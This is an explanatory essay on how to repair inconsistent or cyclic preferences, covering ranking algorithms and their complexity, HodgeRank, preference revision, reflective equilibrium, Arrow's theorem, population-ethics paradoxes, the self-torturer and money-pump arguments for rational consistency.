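*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that the nearest rankings can be found in two steps. The person removes as few arrows as possible to break every cycle, then fills the gaps in any way that creates no new cycle. Filling the gaps is easy, but finding the fewest arrows to remove is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing it would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, such as planning the shortest route through many cities. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking every ranking is not fast, since seven options have 5,040 rankings and twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18.

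Small problems are still manageable. A computer can find the best order for every subset of the options, working from smaller subsets to larger ones. Twenty options have only about a million subsets, so this takes little time.

Many larger problems also split into smaller ones. If someone prefers every fruit to every vegetable, all the nearest rankings keep the fruit on top, so she can rank the fruit and the vegetables separately. Conitzer shows how to use such groups of similar options when combining votes. If the options keep dividing into smaller groups, all the way down, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

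Approximations help too. Anyone can keep at least half of her one-way preferences by listing the options in any order and reversing the list if it contradicts more than half of them. If she has compared every pair, fast methods can get as close to the smallest number of removals as she likes. If some comparisons are missing, the Unique Games Conjecture implies that no fast method can always stay within a fixed multiple of the smallest number, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026.

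So computing time is no obstacle for someone choosing between a dozen careers, though it could be for someone who wanted to repair all her preferences at once. Even listing the consistent rankings nearest to her preferences could take too long. Suppose 30 options fall into ten groups of three, with a cycle in each group, and she prefers everything in each group to everything in the next. Each group has three nearest rankings, so the whole set has 3^10, or 59,049, nearest rankings.

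One might at least want the procedure to preserve any preferences that were already consistent. She ranks any selection of 20 options consistently if it contains two from each of the ten groups, and there are 59,049 such selections. Any single ranking of all 30 options agrees with her on at most 2^10, or 1,024, of them. A procedure that preserved each selection in at least one ranking would therefore have to return at least 58 rankings, and this minimum grows exponentially with the number of groups.

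### Strong and weak preferences

Ties are less likely if some preferences are stronger than others. Suppose the shopper prefers box 1 to box 2 by 4 points, box 2 to box 3 by 2 points, and box 3 to box 1 by 1 point. If she reverses the weakest preference, she gets the ranking 1, 2, 3.

A method called HodgeRank gives a different answer. It looks for scores whose differences match her margins as closely as possible, in the sense of having the smallest total squared error. If her margins came from fixed scores, they would add up to zero around the circle, but hers add up to 7. HodgeRank takes a third of this from each margin:

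box 1 − box 2 = 4 − 7/3 = 5/3

box 2 − box 3 = 2 − 7/3 = −1/3

box 3 − box 1 = 1 − 7/3 = −4/3

The ranking is now 1, 3, 2. Box 3 ranks above box 2, although she said she preferred box 2, because box 2 lost so heavily to box 1. Both methods rank box 1 first, but they give different second choices if box 1 sells out. HodgeRank has the advantage of being fast, even for large problems.

If all the shopper's margins were equal, HodgeRank would give the boxes equal scores, making her indifferent. That fits the ratings from the earlier example, in which each box's three balls added up to 12. But counting arrows favours a strict ranking, because the nearest strict rankings are two changes away and any ranking with ties is three. Atkinson, Ganz and colleagues (2024) propose another rule, for combining votes, that treats a cycle as a tie and removes all of it. With equal margins, this rule would remove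 all three of the shopper's preferences.

niplav asks whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one. If the result has to rank every pair without ties, the answer makes no difference, because each further arrow she removes means one more that she has to add. It does matter if she can leave gaps. She could break her cycle by reversing one preference, which takes one removal and one addition, or by dropping two preferences and keeping the third. If removals count for less than additions, she should drop two. She would then have no cycle, but her preferences would be incomplete.

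None of these methods repairs the Allais answers. If someone prefers gamble A to B and D to C, her preferences form two arrows and no cycle, so the arrow method changes nothing. She could satisfy independence by choosing either B over A or C over D, but each requires one reversal, so counting reversals doesn't determine which to change. niplav looked for a general way to repair preferences over gambles and did not find one.

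### Repairing general statements

People often express preferences as general statements, each of which produces many arrows. Rauer, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences*, study how to repair statements pooled from several people. One of their examples, recast as a couple looking for a home, has five:

1. Any home on a quiet street is better than any home on a busy one.
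2. A house on a quiet street is better than a house on a busy one.
3. On a busy street, a house is better than a flat.
4. A flat is better than a house on the same kind of street.
5. A busy street is better than a quiet one for the same kind of home.

Statement 5 contradicts statements 1 and 2, and statement 3 contradicts statement 4. The couple can restore consistency by dropping two statements, either 3 and 5 or 4 and 5. If they count the arrows lost rather than the statements, dropping 3 and 5 is better, because statement 3 compares flats with houses only on busy streets, while statement 4 compares them on both kinds of street.

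They could also remove arrows without considering which statements they came from. But they might then prefer flats on quiet streets and have no preference on busy ones, a pattern that no selection from their five statements would produce.

In tests on randomly generated statements, the repairs that removed the fewest arrows discarded about 1.6 times as many statements as necessary. Dropping the fewest statements was a better compromise, removing 6% more arrows than necessary when the statements were simple and 30% more when some features could outweigh others. Both versions of the problem are NP-hard, but with nine features and about 4,000 arrows, finding a repair that removed the fewest arrows took 90 seconds or less. Breaking the cycles without considering the statements took more than 10,000 seconds.

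### Making room for a new preference

Sometimes a person already knows that one of her preferences must stay, perhaps because it follows from a moral rule she has accepted, and has to fit the others around it. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, illustrate this with a streaming service that believes a user prefers an arthouse film to a biopic and the biopic to a comedy. The user then reports preferring the comedy to the arthouse film. The service must now put the comedy above the arthouse film, but it can put the biopic in three places:

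- **Comedy, arthouse, biopic** reverses two of the original three comparisons.
- **Biopic, comedy, arthouse** also reverses two.
- **Comedy, biopic, arthouse** reverses all three.

The first two, "biopic, comedy, arthouse" and "comedy, arthouse, biopic", are equally near the original ranking under any measure of distance that ignores the names of the films and gives the same distance in both directions. Renaming the arthouse film "comedy", the biopic "arthouse" and the comedy "biopic" turns the distance from the original ranking to "biopic, comedy, arthouse" into the distance from "comedy, arthouse, biopic" to the original ranking. The two distances are equal because neither renaming the films nor reversing the direction changes the distance.

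To choose between them, the service needs to know which of the user's old preferences is firmer. The first ranking is better if the user cares more about placing the arthouse film above the biopic, and the second is better if the user cares more about placing the biopic above the comedy. Haret and Wallner show that a procedure can always give a single answer if it has a suitable ranking of the person's comparisons, which amounts to a preference about which preferences to keep.

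The reason for the new preference can also help in choosing a repair. In an example from *Efficient minimal preference change* (Alechina, Liu and Logan), Alice ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and decides she prefers them. She could move bananas to the top, move apples to the bottom, or rank the fruit as pears, bananas, apples, oranges. Each option reverses three comparisons, so counting reversals can't decide between them. Since she changed her mind because of health, she should ask how healthy pears and oranges are. If bananas are healthier than those too, it makes sense to move bananas to the top and leave the other fruit in order.

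Giving up a single preference in this way takes time proportional to the number of options, but giving up several at once with the smallest possible loss is NP-hard.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have long recommended a procedure that does take reasons into account. The political philosopher John Rawls named it reflective equilibrium, though the idea goes back to Nelson Goodman. A person starts with her judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. Where a judgement and a principle conflict, she changes whichever seems less credible, and she continues until her judgements and principles fit together.

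*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example from ethics. Someone believes that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages from rioters. She also believes that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but must not push a man in front of it to save the five. Then she considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle explains her judgements about the judge and the push, but it forbids diverting the trolley. She can give up her judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley, or look for another principle.

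Critics object that people who start with different judgements will end up with different ones, and that even one person's result may depend on the order in which she makes her adjustments. Freivogel tested this with a computer model that scores each combination of judgements and principles:

score = 0.55 × fit + 0.35 × system + 0.10 × faithfulness

"Fit" measures how well the principles account for the judgements, "system" is higher when a few principles cover many cases, and "faithfulness" measures how close the judgements are to the original ones. The program alternately adjusts the principles and the judgements to raise the score. In the trolley example, it adds the principle and drops the judgement that the bystander may divert the trolley.

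Freivogel ran the model 26,000 times, each time with seven sentences linked by random arguments and with random initial judgements. A run counted as successful if it reached the highest possible score and the principles accounted for exactly the judgements that remained. Of the 13,621 successful runs, 10,440 (77%) had only one such result, so about 40% of all runs led to a unique equilibrium.

Different starting points usually led to different results. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of runs that had the same sentences and arguments but different initial judgements, and in which each run had a unique equilibrium. Only 648 pairs (27%) reached the same equilibrium. Still, the process brought judgements closer together. Among all pairs of successful runs, the share with compatible judgements rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end.

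The process also reduced the number of positions. In another set of simulations, the model began from every possible set of initial judgements. In a typical case, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several positions without justifying just anything. However, every sentence in these simulations was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another. Someone who wants to know whether a particular judgement is right may therefore get either answer, depending on her initial judgements.

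The model probably makes unique results look too common. It has only seven sentences, but a careful use of the method on a real question can involve more than a hundred, which leaves more room for ties. Freivogel also chose the three weights because they often led to a full equilibrium. A person who gave more weight to her original judgements might keep the one about diverting the trolley. On the other hand, the people in the model never talk to each other, while real people who learned that others had reached a different equilibrium might revise their judgements again.

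### Choosing between repairs

A consistent ranking always exists, because any ordering of the options is consistent, but it may be that every such ranking sacrifices a value the person cannot accept losing. At least one ranking is always closest to the person's original preferences, but when there are many options and some comparisons are missing, several rankings usually tie for closest.

Further standards could rule out some of the candidates. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed 23 constraints on rational preferences, some of which concern what a person prefers as well as whether her preferences are consistent. For example, he held that it is irrational to prefer being dead for no reason, because one has to be alive to make rational choices. Such a constraint excludes some rankings that satisfy all the axioms, but it would not help the shopper,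 whose boxes are all reasonable things to want.

A person whose preferences form a cycle can toss a coin and stick to the result when little depends on the choice. If the cycle is among three careers, she would do better to ask which comparison she trusts least, or which principle she wants to live by, and her answer will depend on what she values. How to measure the distance between her preferences and a consistent ranking also depends on what she values. Counting every pairwise preference equally treats a whim as no easier to give up than a lifelong commitment, and using HodgeRank assumes that she can say how much stronger one preference is than another.

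This matters more when someone else repairs the preferences. niplav imagines an AI assistant that learns the preferences of a person addicted to gambling and finds a cycle that makes the person lose money at the casino. The assistant could break the cycle by removing either the wish to gamble or the wish to keep the money. If these changes are equally small, the assistant needs another way to choose between them. So would any system meant to follow people's extrapolated volition, which is what they would want after ideal reflection.

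## Value conflicts that no ranking can satisfy

The ornament shopper loses little whichever preference she gives up. Other conflicts may be more serious, because every consistent ranking would violate something the person cares deeply about. Economists and philosophers have looked for such conflicts in choices with several criteria, the value of future populations, small steps towards a bad outcome, and the need for something to strive for.

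### Several criteria in one person

A woman is choosing between three flats:

| | Monthly rent | Hours of sun a day | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | £900 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Flat B | £1,000 | 6 | 40 minutes |
| Flat C | £1,100 | 4 | 20 minutes |

Suppose a renter compares flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better on more criteria. She prefers A to B for its rent and commute, B to C for its rent and sun, and C to A for its sun and commute. Each criterion gives a clear ranking, but together they produce a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes can produce cycles in the same way.

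In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) used this analogy to explain cycles that experimenters had found in people's choices. He concluded that in many economic situations no utility function could describe people's preferences even approximately. That conclusion looks too strong, because most people scored well in the later budget experiments, though those experiments gave them few criteria to weigh.

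The woman could combine her criteria in some other way, but a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 limits her options. Arrow was writing about voters. With criteria in their place, his conditions are:

- The rule always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- It works however the criteria happen to rank the options.
- An option that is better on every criterion ranks higher.
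- No single criterion always decides.
- The ranking of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

Arrow called the last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It restricts the information a rule may use, unlike the axiom of the same name, which concerns the effect of adding options to a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that no rule meets all five conditions except in the simplest cases.

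The reason is easiest to see for rules that treat all criteria alike and all flats alike. When two criteria favour one flat and the third favours another, such a rule can rank the first flat higher, rank it lower, or call the two equal. With the flats in the table, ranking it higher produces the cycle, and ranking it lower produces the same cycle in reverse. Calling them equal fails if the criteria rank the flats like this:

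- Rent: A, B, C
- Sun: A, C, B
- Commute: B, A, C

Suppose two options count as equal whenever three criteria split two to one between them. If A and B split the criteria this way, and so do B and C, then A and C must also be equal, even if A is better than C on all three criteria. Arrow's theorem shows that treating the criteria unequally doesn't solve the problem unless one criterion always decides.

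But these conditions ignore how much better one flat is than another. Arrow left this out because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A single person may well be able to compare the strengths of her own preferences. Suppose the woman would pay £50 a month for an extra hour of sun and £5 a month to cut a minute from her commute. She can then work out what each flat really costs her:

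Flat A: 900 − 2 × 50 + 30 × 5 = £950

Flat B: 1,000 − 6 × 50 + 40 × 5 = £900

Flat C: 1,100 − 4 × 50 + 20 × 5 = £1,000

She should take B, although A is better on two of the three criteria.

Rough grades can be enough to rank the options. If she grades A's rent as good, its sun as poor and its commute as acceptable, its middle grade is "acceptable". If C gets poor, good and good, its middle grade is "good", so it ranks above A. Ranking options by their middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once those conditions are restated for grades. But this method makes sense only if a "good" rent counts for as much as "good" sun, so she still has to compare the criteria with each other.

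The philosopher Susan Hurley gave another reason to doubt that the theorem applies to one person's moral values. Voters can change their minds, so a voting rule has to work for any combination of rankings. But a moral value such as honesty can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for combining moral values doesn't have to work for any other ranking. Some versions of the theorem apply to a single set of rankings, but they require the rule to treat two pairs of options alike whenever the criteria rank both pairs in the same pattern. Someone choosing a flat has no reason to accept this requirement if they care how much sunnier one flat is than another, and not only which is sunnier.

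Even if Arrow's theorem does not apply, two people who rank the flats identically on each criterion can still choose differently. According to Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010), the economist Ulrich Krause, who applied the theorem to individuals with Ian Steedman in the 1980s, calls a person's way of combining her rankings her "character". The woman's cycle came from counting how many criteria favoured each flat, which is a poor way to combine them. The cycle does not show that cheap rent, sunlight and a short commute are incompatible values.

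### More people or better lives

Population ethics compares possible populations that differ in how many people exist and how well their lives go. The philosopher Derek Parfit published a famous puzzle about this in 1984, the mere addition paradox. Suppose one can measure a person's welfare over her life, with 100 for an excellent life, 1 for a life barely worth living, and negative numbers for lives that are worse than nothing. Compare three populations:

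| | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 each |
| A+ | 200 | 100 for half of them, 40 for the rest |
| B | 200 | 75 each |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because welfare is distributed equally and its average rises from 70 to 75. If "at least as good as" is transitive, B is better than A.

The same reasoning applies to B. Each round doubles the population and cuts everyone's welfare by a quarter, so after 16 rounds there are about 6.6 million people with a welfare of 1. This leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Anyone who judges each round an improvement but still prefers the original 100 people to the final population has a preference cycle.

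A few philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others reject a step in the argument for it, usually the addition of people. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius, 1999) reports that Parfit had doubts about adding people who are much worse off than the rest. But the added people don't have to be much worse off. If each round adds people at 90% of the existing welfare level and then moves everyone to 96% of the existing level, the argument still works, though it takes 113 rounds to bring welfare from 100 down to 1.

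Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves a contradiction from five premises that are harder to reject:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, that population is better.
- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living is at least as good as slightly improving one other person's life.
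- Making one person slightly worse off is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- For some number of lives of suffering, adding any number of people with good lives instead is at least as good.
- For some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

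With suitable numbers of people, these premises produce a cycle among four populations:

1. Many excellent lives and some terrible ones.
2. The same number of people, with fewer excellent lives and the rest barely worth living.
3. A vast number of people, all with lives barely worth living.
4. The same vast number, all slightly worse off than in population 3 but with lives still just worth living.

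Population 1 is at least as good as 2, because its extra excellent lives make up for the terrible ones. Population 2 is at least as good as 3, because its excellent lives are worth more than any number of lives barely worth living. Population 3 is better than 4, because everyone is better off. But 4 is also at least as good as 1, because we can turn 1 into 4 by replacing the terrible lives with a great many lives barely worth living, then lowering the excellent lives step by step while raising enough of the others.

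Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself remove this contradiction. Someone who ranks populations by total welfare avoids it by rejecting the last premise. On that view, a population of 1,000 people at −100 and 300,000 people at 1, with a total of 200,000, is better than a population of 1,000 people at 100, with a total of 100,000. Many people willing to accept the Repugnant Conclusion would find this much harder to accept.

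Comparing strengths across criteria solves the problem of the flats, but Arrhenius's proof works even if one knows exactly how everyone's welfare compares. Giving up transitivity isn't enough either, because Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows that the theorems can be proved without it. When their premises are restated as claims about what one ought to choose, they imply that in some situations every available action is wrong.

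This is the strongest of the arguments that important values conflict, but it applies only to people who hold all five premises. Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs must be false. If there is a fact about which population is better, giving up the false belief corrects a mistake. If there is no such fact, and the premises only express what a person cares about, she has to give up something she values.

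### Steps that each seem worth taking

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a person wearing a device that gives a constant electric shock. Its dial runs from 0 (painless) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week she may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it down. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so she always prefers the higher one and the money. At 1,000 she has $10 million and would give it all back to return to 0.

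*Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) argues that neighbouring settings cannot all feel the same. Suppose she tries each setting many times and records how often it hurts. If every setting had the same record as the one before it, setting 1,000 would have the same record as setting 0. So some steps must change the record, even if they only raise how often she feels slight discomfort from 18% to 19%.

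If she would pay more than $10 million to escape the pain at 1,000, she values avoiding it at an average of more than $10,000 per step. So if the harms of the separate steps add up to the total, at least one step is not worth taking, even though she might reply that $10,000 always makes up for a difference this small.

Voorhoeve and Binmore think she goes wrong because she ignores small differences in pain when comparing neighbouring settings, much as Tversky's students ignored small differences in the chance of winning. They suggest comparing each setting with 0 instead. She might need $60,000 to give up the chance of moving from 0 to setting 11, and might pay $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to setting 749. Pricing every setting this way produces a transitive ranking.

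Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The smoker then faces an identical choice every time, so if her preferences are stable, expected utility theory implies that she should smoke either every cigarette or none. Yet it seems reasonable to want to smoke a few and then stop.

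Their own solution is that some goals are vague. No single cigarette ruins a person's health, and no single turn of the dial makes life unbearable, but someone whose goal is to avoid these results still has to stop before it is too late. She can have good reason to stop at some point without having a reason to stop at any particular point.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that this may be only another version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. People agree that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, though not about where, so it is no reason to change the theory of rational choice.

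Even those who defend her preferences disagree about what she should do. Quinn thought she should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. MacIntosh, in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), holds that choosing from intransitive preferences is not irrational. According to Andreou, MacIntosh thinks she should go all the way to 1,000 if her preferences really are intransitive, because at every setting she prefers the next one.

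Most people would sooner conclude that she shouldn't always prefer the next setting. She wants money and a life without severe pain, and a low setting gives her some money without severe pain. Her mistake is following the rule that one more step never matters. She can drop that rule without giving up either value, though she may still be unable to say exactly where to stop.

### Nothing left to strive for

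In *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, Häggström (2014) asks whether any future could satisfy human values. He imagines everyone lying in bed on life support, with electrodes giving them the greatest possible pleasure. He thinks almost everyone would reject this future because it leaves people nothing to strive for. So a good future must contain something worth striving for.

In such a future, F1, people still lack something they are striving for. Let F2 be the same except that they have achieved it. F2 must be better, since otherwise the goal would not have been worth striving for. If people in F2 still have something to strive for, there is an even better future, F3, and so on. If the series ends, people in the last future have nothing left to strive for, which is what made the future considered earlier unacceptable. Each future is therefore better than the one before it, but the last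 is worse than F1.

If new goals always appear, the series of futures never ends and has no cycle. Every future has a better one after it, just as every number has a larger one. A person with these preferences is consistent, even though no future is the best.

If the series does end, the weak point is the last step. Achieving the final goal also removes the last thing to strive for, so the two futures differ in two ways. Suppose people have three goals, each achieved goal is worth 10 points, and having at least one goal left is worth 30:

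| Goals achieved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future | 30 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

This ranking is consistent, and under it the best future is the one in which people achieve two goals. But it oddly implies that people should strive for the third goal and hope not to reach it.

A reader commenting on Häggström's essay avoids this by valuing the whole sequence: choosing a goal, looking for ways to reach it, overcoming unexpected obstacles, succeeding, and reflecting on how one has grown. For example, a climber may be glad to reach the summit but still refuse a helicopter ride there, because she wants to reach it by climbing. She is then comparing whole stretches of life, and can rank "climb and succeed" above both "never reach the top" and "arrive by helicopter".

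We can test this redescription by offering her the helicopter, so it is more than a convenience. Häggström was unsure how serious the problem was and acknowledged that there might be a way around it. The argument shows that a list of finished goals describes people's wants poorly, but it doesn't show that those wants contradict each other.

### Gaps instead of contradictions

A person who can't produce a satisfactory ranking may not have made all the comparisons. Binder notes the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that many people could not rank their children against sums of money without going against what being a parent means to them. Such a parent refuses to compare the two, which is different from preferring the child to the money and then reversing that preference.

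Incomparability is different from indifference. Suppose a student has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 a year in law should be enough to make her prefer law. If she still has no preference with the extra money, the two careers were not equally good to her. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can still be comparable, because they may be "on a par", a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good.

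Gaps offer another way out of the problem of the flats. If the woman can't say how much sun is worth in rent, she can rank one flat above another only when it is better on every criterion. This never produces a cycle, because if A beats B on everything and B beats C on everything, then A beats C on everything too. None of her three flats beats another on every criterion, so she has no preference among them and may take any one. (Whether other people could exploit the gaps is a separate question.)

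Allowing values to leave some pairs of options unranked doesn't always make those values easier to combine. *Plural identities and preference formation*, an earlier version of Binder's work, shows that under slightly modified versions of Arrow's conditions, one value determines both which pairs a person ranks and how she ranks them. If that value leaves a pair unranked, she can't form a preference between the two options, whatever her other values imply.

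One reply to the mere addition paradox is that A+ and A are incomparable, so A+ is neither worse than A nor at least as good. Then B can be better than A+ without being better than A, which blocks the first round of the argument. Arrhenius's theorem is harder to avoid this way because it does not assume that all populations are comparable. Someone who appeals to incomparability must still weaken one of its five premises, for example by replacing "at least as good" with "not worse". This may be easier to accept than rejecting the premise completely.

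The self-torturer cannot use this solution as long as she insists that she prefers every higher setting to the one below. To use it, she would have to admit that for some steps she doesn't know whether the money is worth the pain.

### Separating values from mistakes

We can call an intuition a mistake only if we can tell a person's values from her errors. The writer Phil Goetz argues that this is often impossible. Suppose a moth circles a lamp because it steers by keeping the moon at a constant angle. One could say that it mistakes the lamp for the moon, that it wants to keep bright lights at a constant angle, or that it has a reflex and no beliefs or wants. Goetz thinks there is no principled way to choose between these descriptions, and that human brains mix beliefs, preferences and habits of reasoning in the same way.

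Goetz concludes that people follow no consistent rule when they judge what is a value and what is a bias. Using contraception would be an error if we judged dispositions by what they evolved for, but few people think it is one. If we instead accepted whatever a person now wants, a fear of anything snake-shaped would count as a value to preserve, not a prejudice to overcome, even in a world full of friendly robot snakes. On Goetz's view, a value depends on a person's brain and surroundings as a whole, and there may be no right answer about what it would imply for a very different mind or world.

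People can use their other desires to correct a bad one. Someone who loves sugar but also wants to be healthy can decide that her health matters more without asking what her taste for sugar evolved to do. Goetz accepts that people resolve conflicts this way, but holds that the result depends on a person's whole network of values, which can settle into more than one stable arrangement. Similarly, in Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, different starting points usually led to different results.

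Goetz's argument shows only that the line between values and errors is sometimes blurred. The Bonn participants who had accepted dominance mostly treated their violations of it as mistakes, without needing a theory of evolution to do so. The self-torturer can likewise see where her rule leads and drop it. It is much harder to say which of Arrhenius's five premises is mistaken, because people who understand the proof and have thought about it for years still disagree about which one to give up.

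## Reasons to become consistent, fully or approximately

The ornament shopper can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of them. The usual argument for doing so is that an inconsistent person will pay for things she could have had for nothing.

### The money pump

Suppose a woman prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion, and would pay a few cents to get the one she prefers. She has a slice of mushroom, and a waiter makes her three offers:

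1. For one cent, he will swap her mushroom slice for pineapple.
2. For another cent, he will swap the pineapple for onion.
3. For a third cent, he will swap the onion for mushroom.

She accepts all three and ends up with the slice she started with, three cents poorer. The waiter can then start again. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

She can protect herself if she knows the offers in advance and knows that the waiter will stop as soon as she refuses one. She can tell she would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with mushroom, not onion. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and gets a slice she prefers to the original.

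But another version works even if she looks ahead. The waiter begins by offering to leave her alone with her mushroom slice for one cent. If she refuses, he will offer to swap it for onion, free of charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap it for pineapple, also free. She works backwards:

- At the last offer, she would take pineapple over mushroom.
- At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between onion and pineapple, and would take the onion.
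- At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between onion and mushroom at a cost of one cent. She prefers mushroom, so she pays.

She could have kept her slice without paying by refusing all three offers, and she knew this from the start. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) explains why the order of the offers matters. An earlier money pump assumed that a person would still trust herself to choose rationally later, even after an irrational choice. The argument does not need that assumption if each choice she reaches by working backwards from the last offer ends the series.

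### Which axioms the argument supports

The fullest defence of such arguments is Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). It does not claim that people are likely to meet such a waiter. Its claim is that rational preferences could never force someone to pay for what she knows she could keep for free, so preferences that would do so in any possible situation are irrational. The argument needs several assumptions:

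- If she prefers one thing to another, she would give up some small amount of money, or of something else she values, to get it.
- She knows all the offers in advance, and her preferences stay the same throughout.
- At each point she considers only the options still open to her, not those she has already passed up.

Cyclic preferences are the easiest to exploit, but a similar scheme works against some violations of independence. Suppose a woman prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. She holds a ticket with a 25% chance of winning her the 80% gamble, which gives her a 20% chance of $4,000 overall. A dealer tells her that if the ticket wins, he will offer her $3,000 instead of the gamble. She knows she would accept, so keeping the ticket would give her a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less. She therefore pays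 the dealer a dollar not to make the offer. She could have kept both the ticket and the dollar by planning to refuse the offer.

She might reply that winning nothing is worse after turning down $3,000, because she would regret the choice. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to care about an opportunity once it has gone. Allais could have rejected that view, as could the Bonn participants who cared about regret. The argument is therefore weaker against people who violate independence for such a reason than against someone who merely has cyclic preferences among pizzas.

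The arguments for the other axioms need more assumptions. The coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra grain of sugar has no strict cycle, but if she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, an exploiter can create one by adding small charges, since a cent should be enough to make her prefer one cup to the other. This argument for transitivity assumes that her preferences are complete, as does the argument for independence in its full strength.

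Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for continuity. Someone who refuses every risk of death, however small, would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion chance as a one-in-a-thousand chance. An exploiter could collect that sum for removing a negligible risk, but the person paying would still get something in return.

### Keeping to a plan

The pizza eater could decide in advance to refuse every offer, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson replies that she must then either act against her preferences or change them. If she still prefers pineapple when the last offer comes, refusing it goes against everything she cares about at that moment. If her plan has changed what she prefers, she has escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do.

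This is a good defence of the argument, but it doesn't show that she has a practical problem. People do keep to plans they would rather abandon, and most would lose patience with the waiter after a few swaps. A person can therefore have cyclic preferences and rarely be worse off because of them.

Some critics object that money pumps would count against consistent preferences too, because even a consistent person could fall for one. Suppose an exploiter offers her more and more money in an endless series of trades. Each trade looks worth accepting, but if she never stops, the exploiter takes all the money back and charges a fee. Gustafsson again appeals to foresight, replying that someone who expected to accept every later offer would refuse the first, so it cannot be rational to accept them all.

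### Gaps in a ranking

An agent with gaps in its preferences may be able to avoid the pump while keeping those gaps. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) gives the example of someone who owns a Fabergé egg and cannot rank it against a long-lost wedding album, even when a dollar is added or taken away. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they leave her a dollar poorer.

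Thornley suggests never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. An agent who follows this rule and has given up the egg would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. If her strict preferences are transitive, and she knows what offers are coming and can work backwards from them, the rule protects her from every pump of this type. It also never makes her choose an option she likes less than another available one.

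Gustafsson objects to any requirement of this kind because the original egg is a sunk cost, no longer available when the agent makes her second choice. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so it is hard to see why taking the egg minus a dollar would be irrational. Without such a requirement, a more elaborate series of offers can guarantee that she pays.

But the rule can protect her even if rationality doesn't require it, as long as she is willing to follow it, and she has no preference against doing so. Some defenders of completeness reply that she will then look like someone who has filled the gap in her preferences. That may be true of the choices she makes after the first, but it doesn't give her a reason to decide in advance how many dollars an album is worth.

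So money pumps pose little threat to a person who cannot rank two careers. Thornley infers that if completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms fail too, because they rely on it. That conclusion is too broad, because the arguments against strict cycles and against the ticket holder's choices do not assume completeness.

### Why losing money should matter to an inconsistent person

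Katja Grace has questioned whether a person with inconsistent preferences has any reason to mind the resulting losses. Suppose a man is equally happy with an apple or $1, and with an apple or $2. He will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, or do the same in reverse. By his own standards, $1 is as good as $2, and repeating the swaps makes it as good as any other sum. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to him, it is worth both one apple and two apples, so his preferences about bread become inconsistent too.

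If everything is worth the same to him, losing money is no worse than gaining it, and he has no more reason to make his preferences more consistent than to make them less so. Similarly, the pizza eater lost three cents only by making three changes she welcomed, and it is unclear why she should give more weight to the loss than to the improvements.

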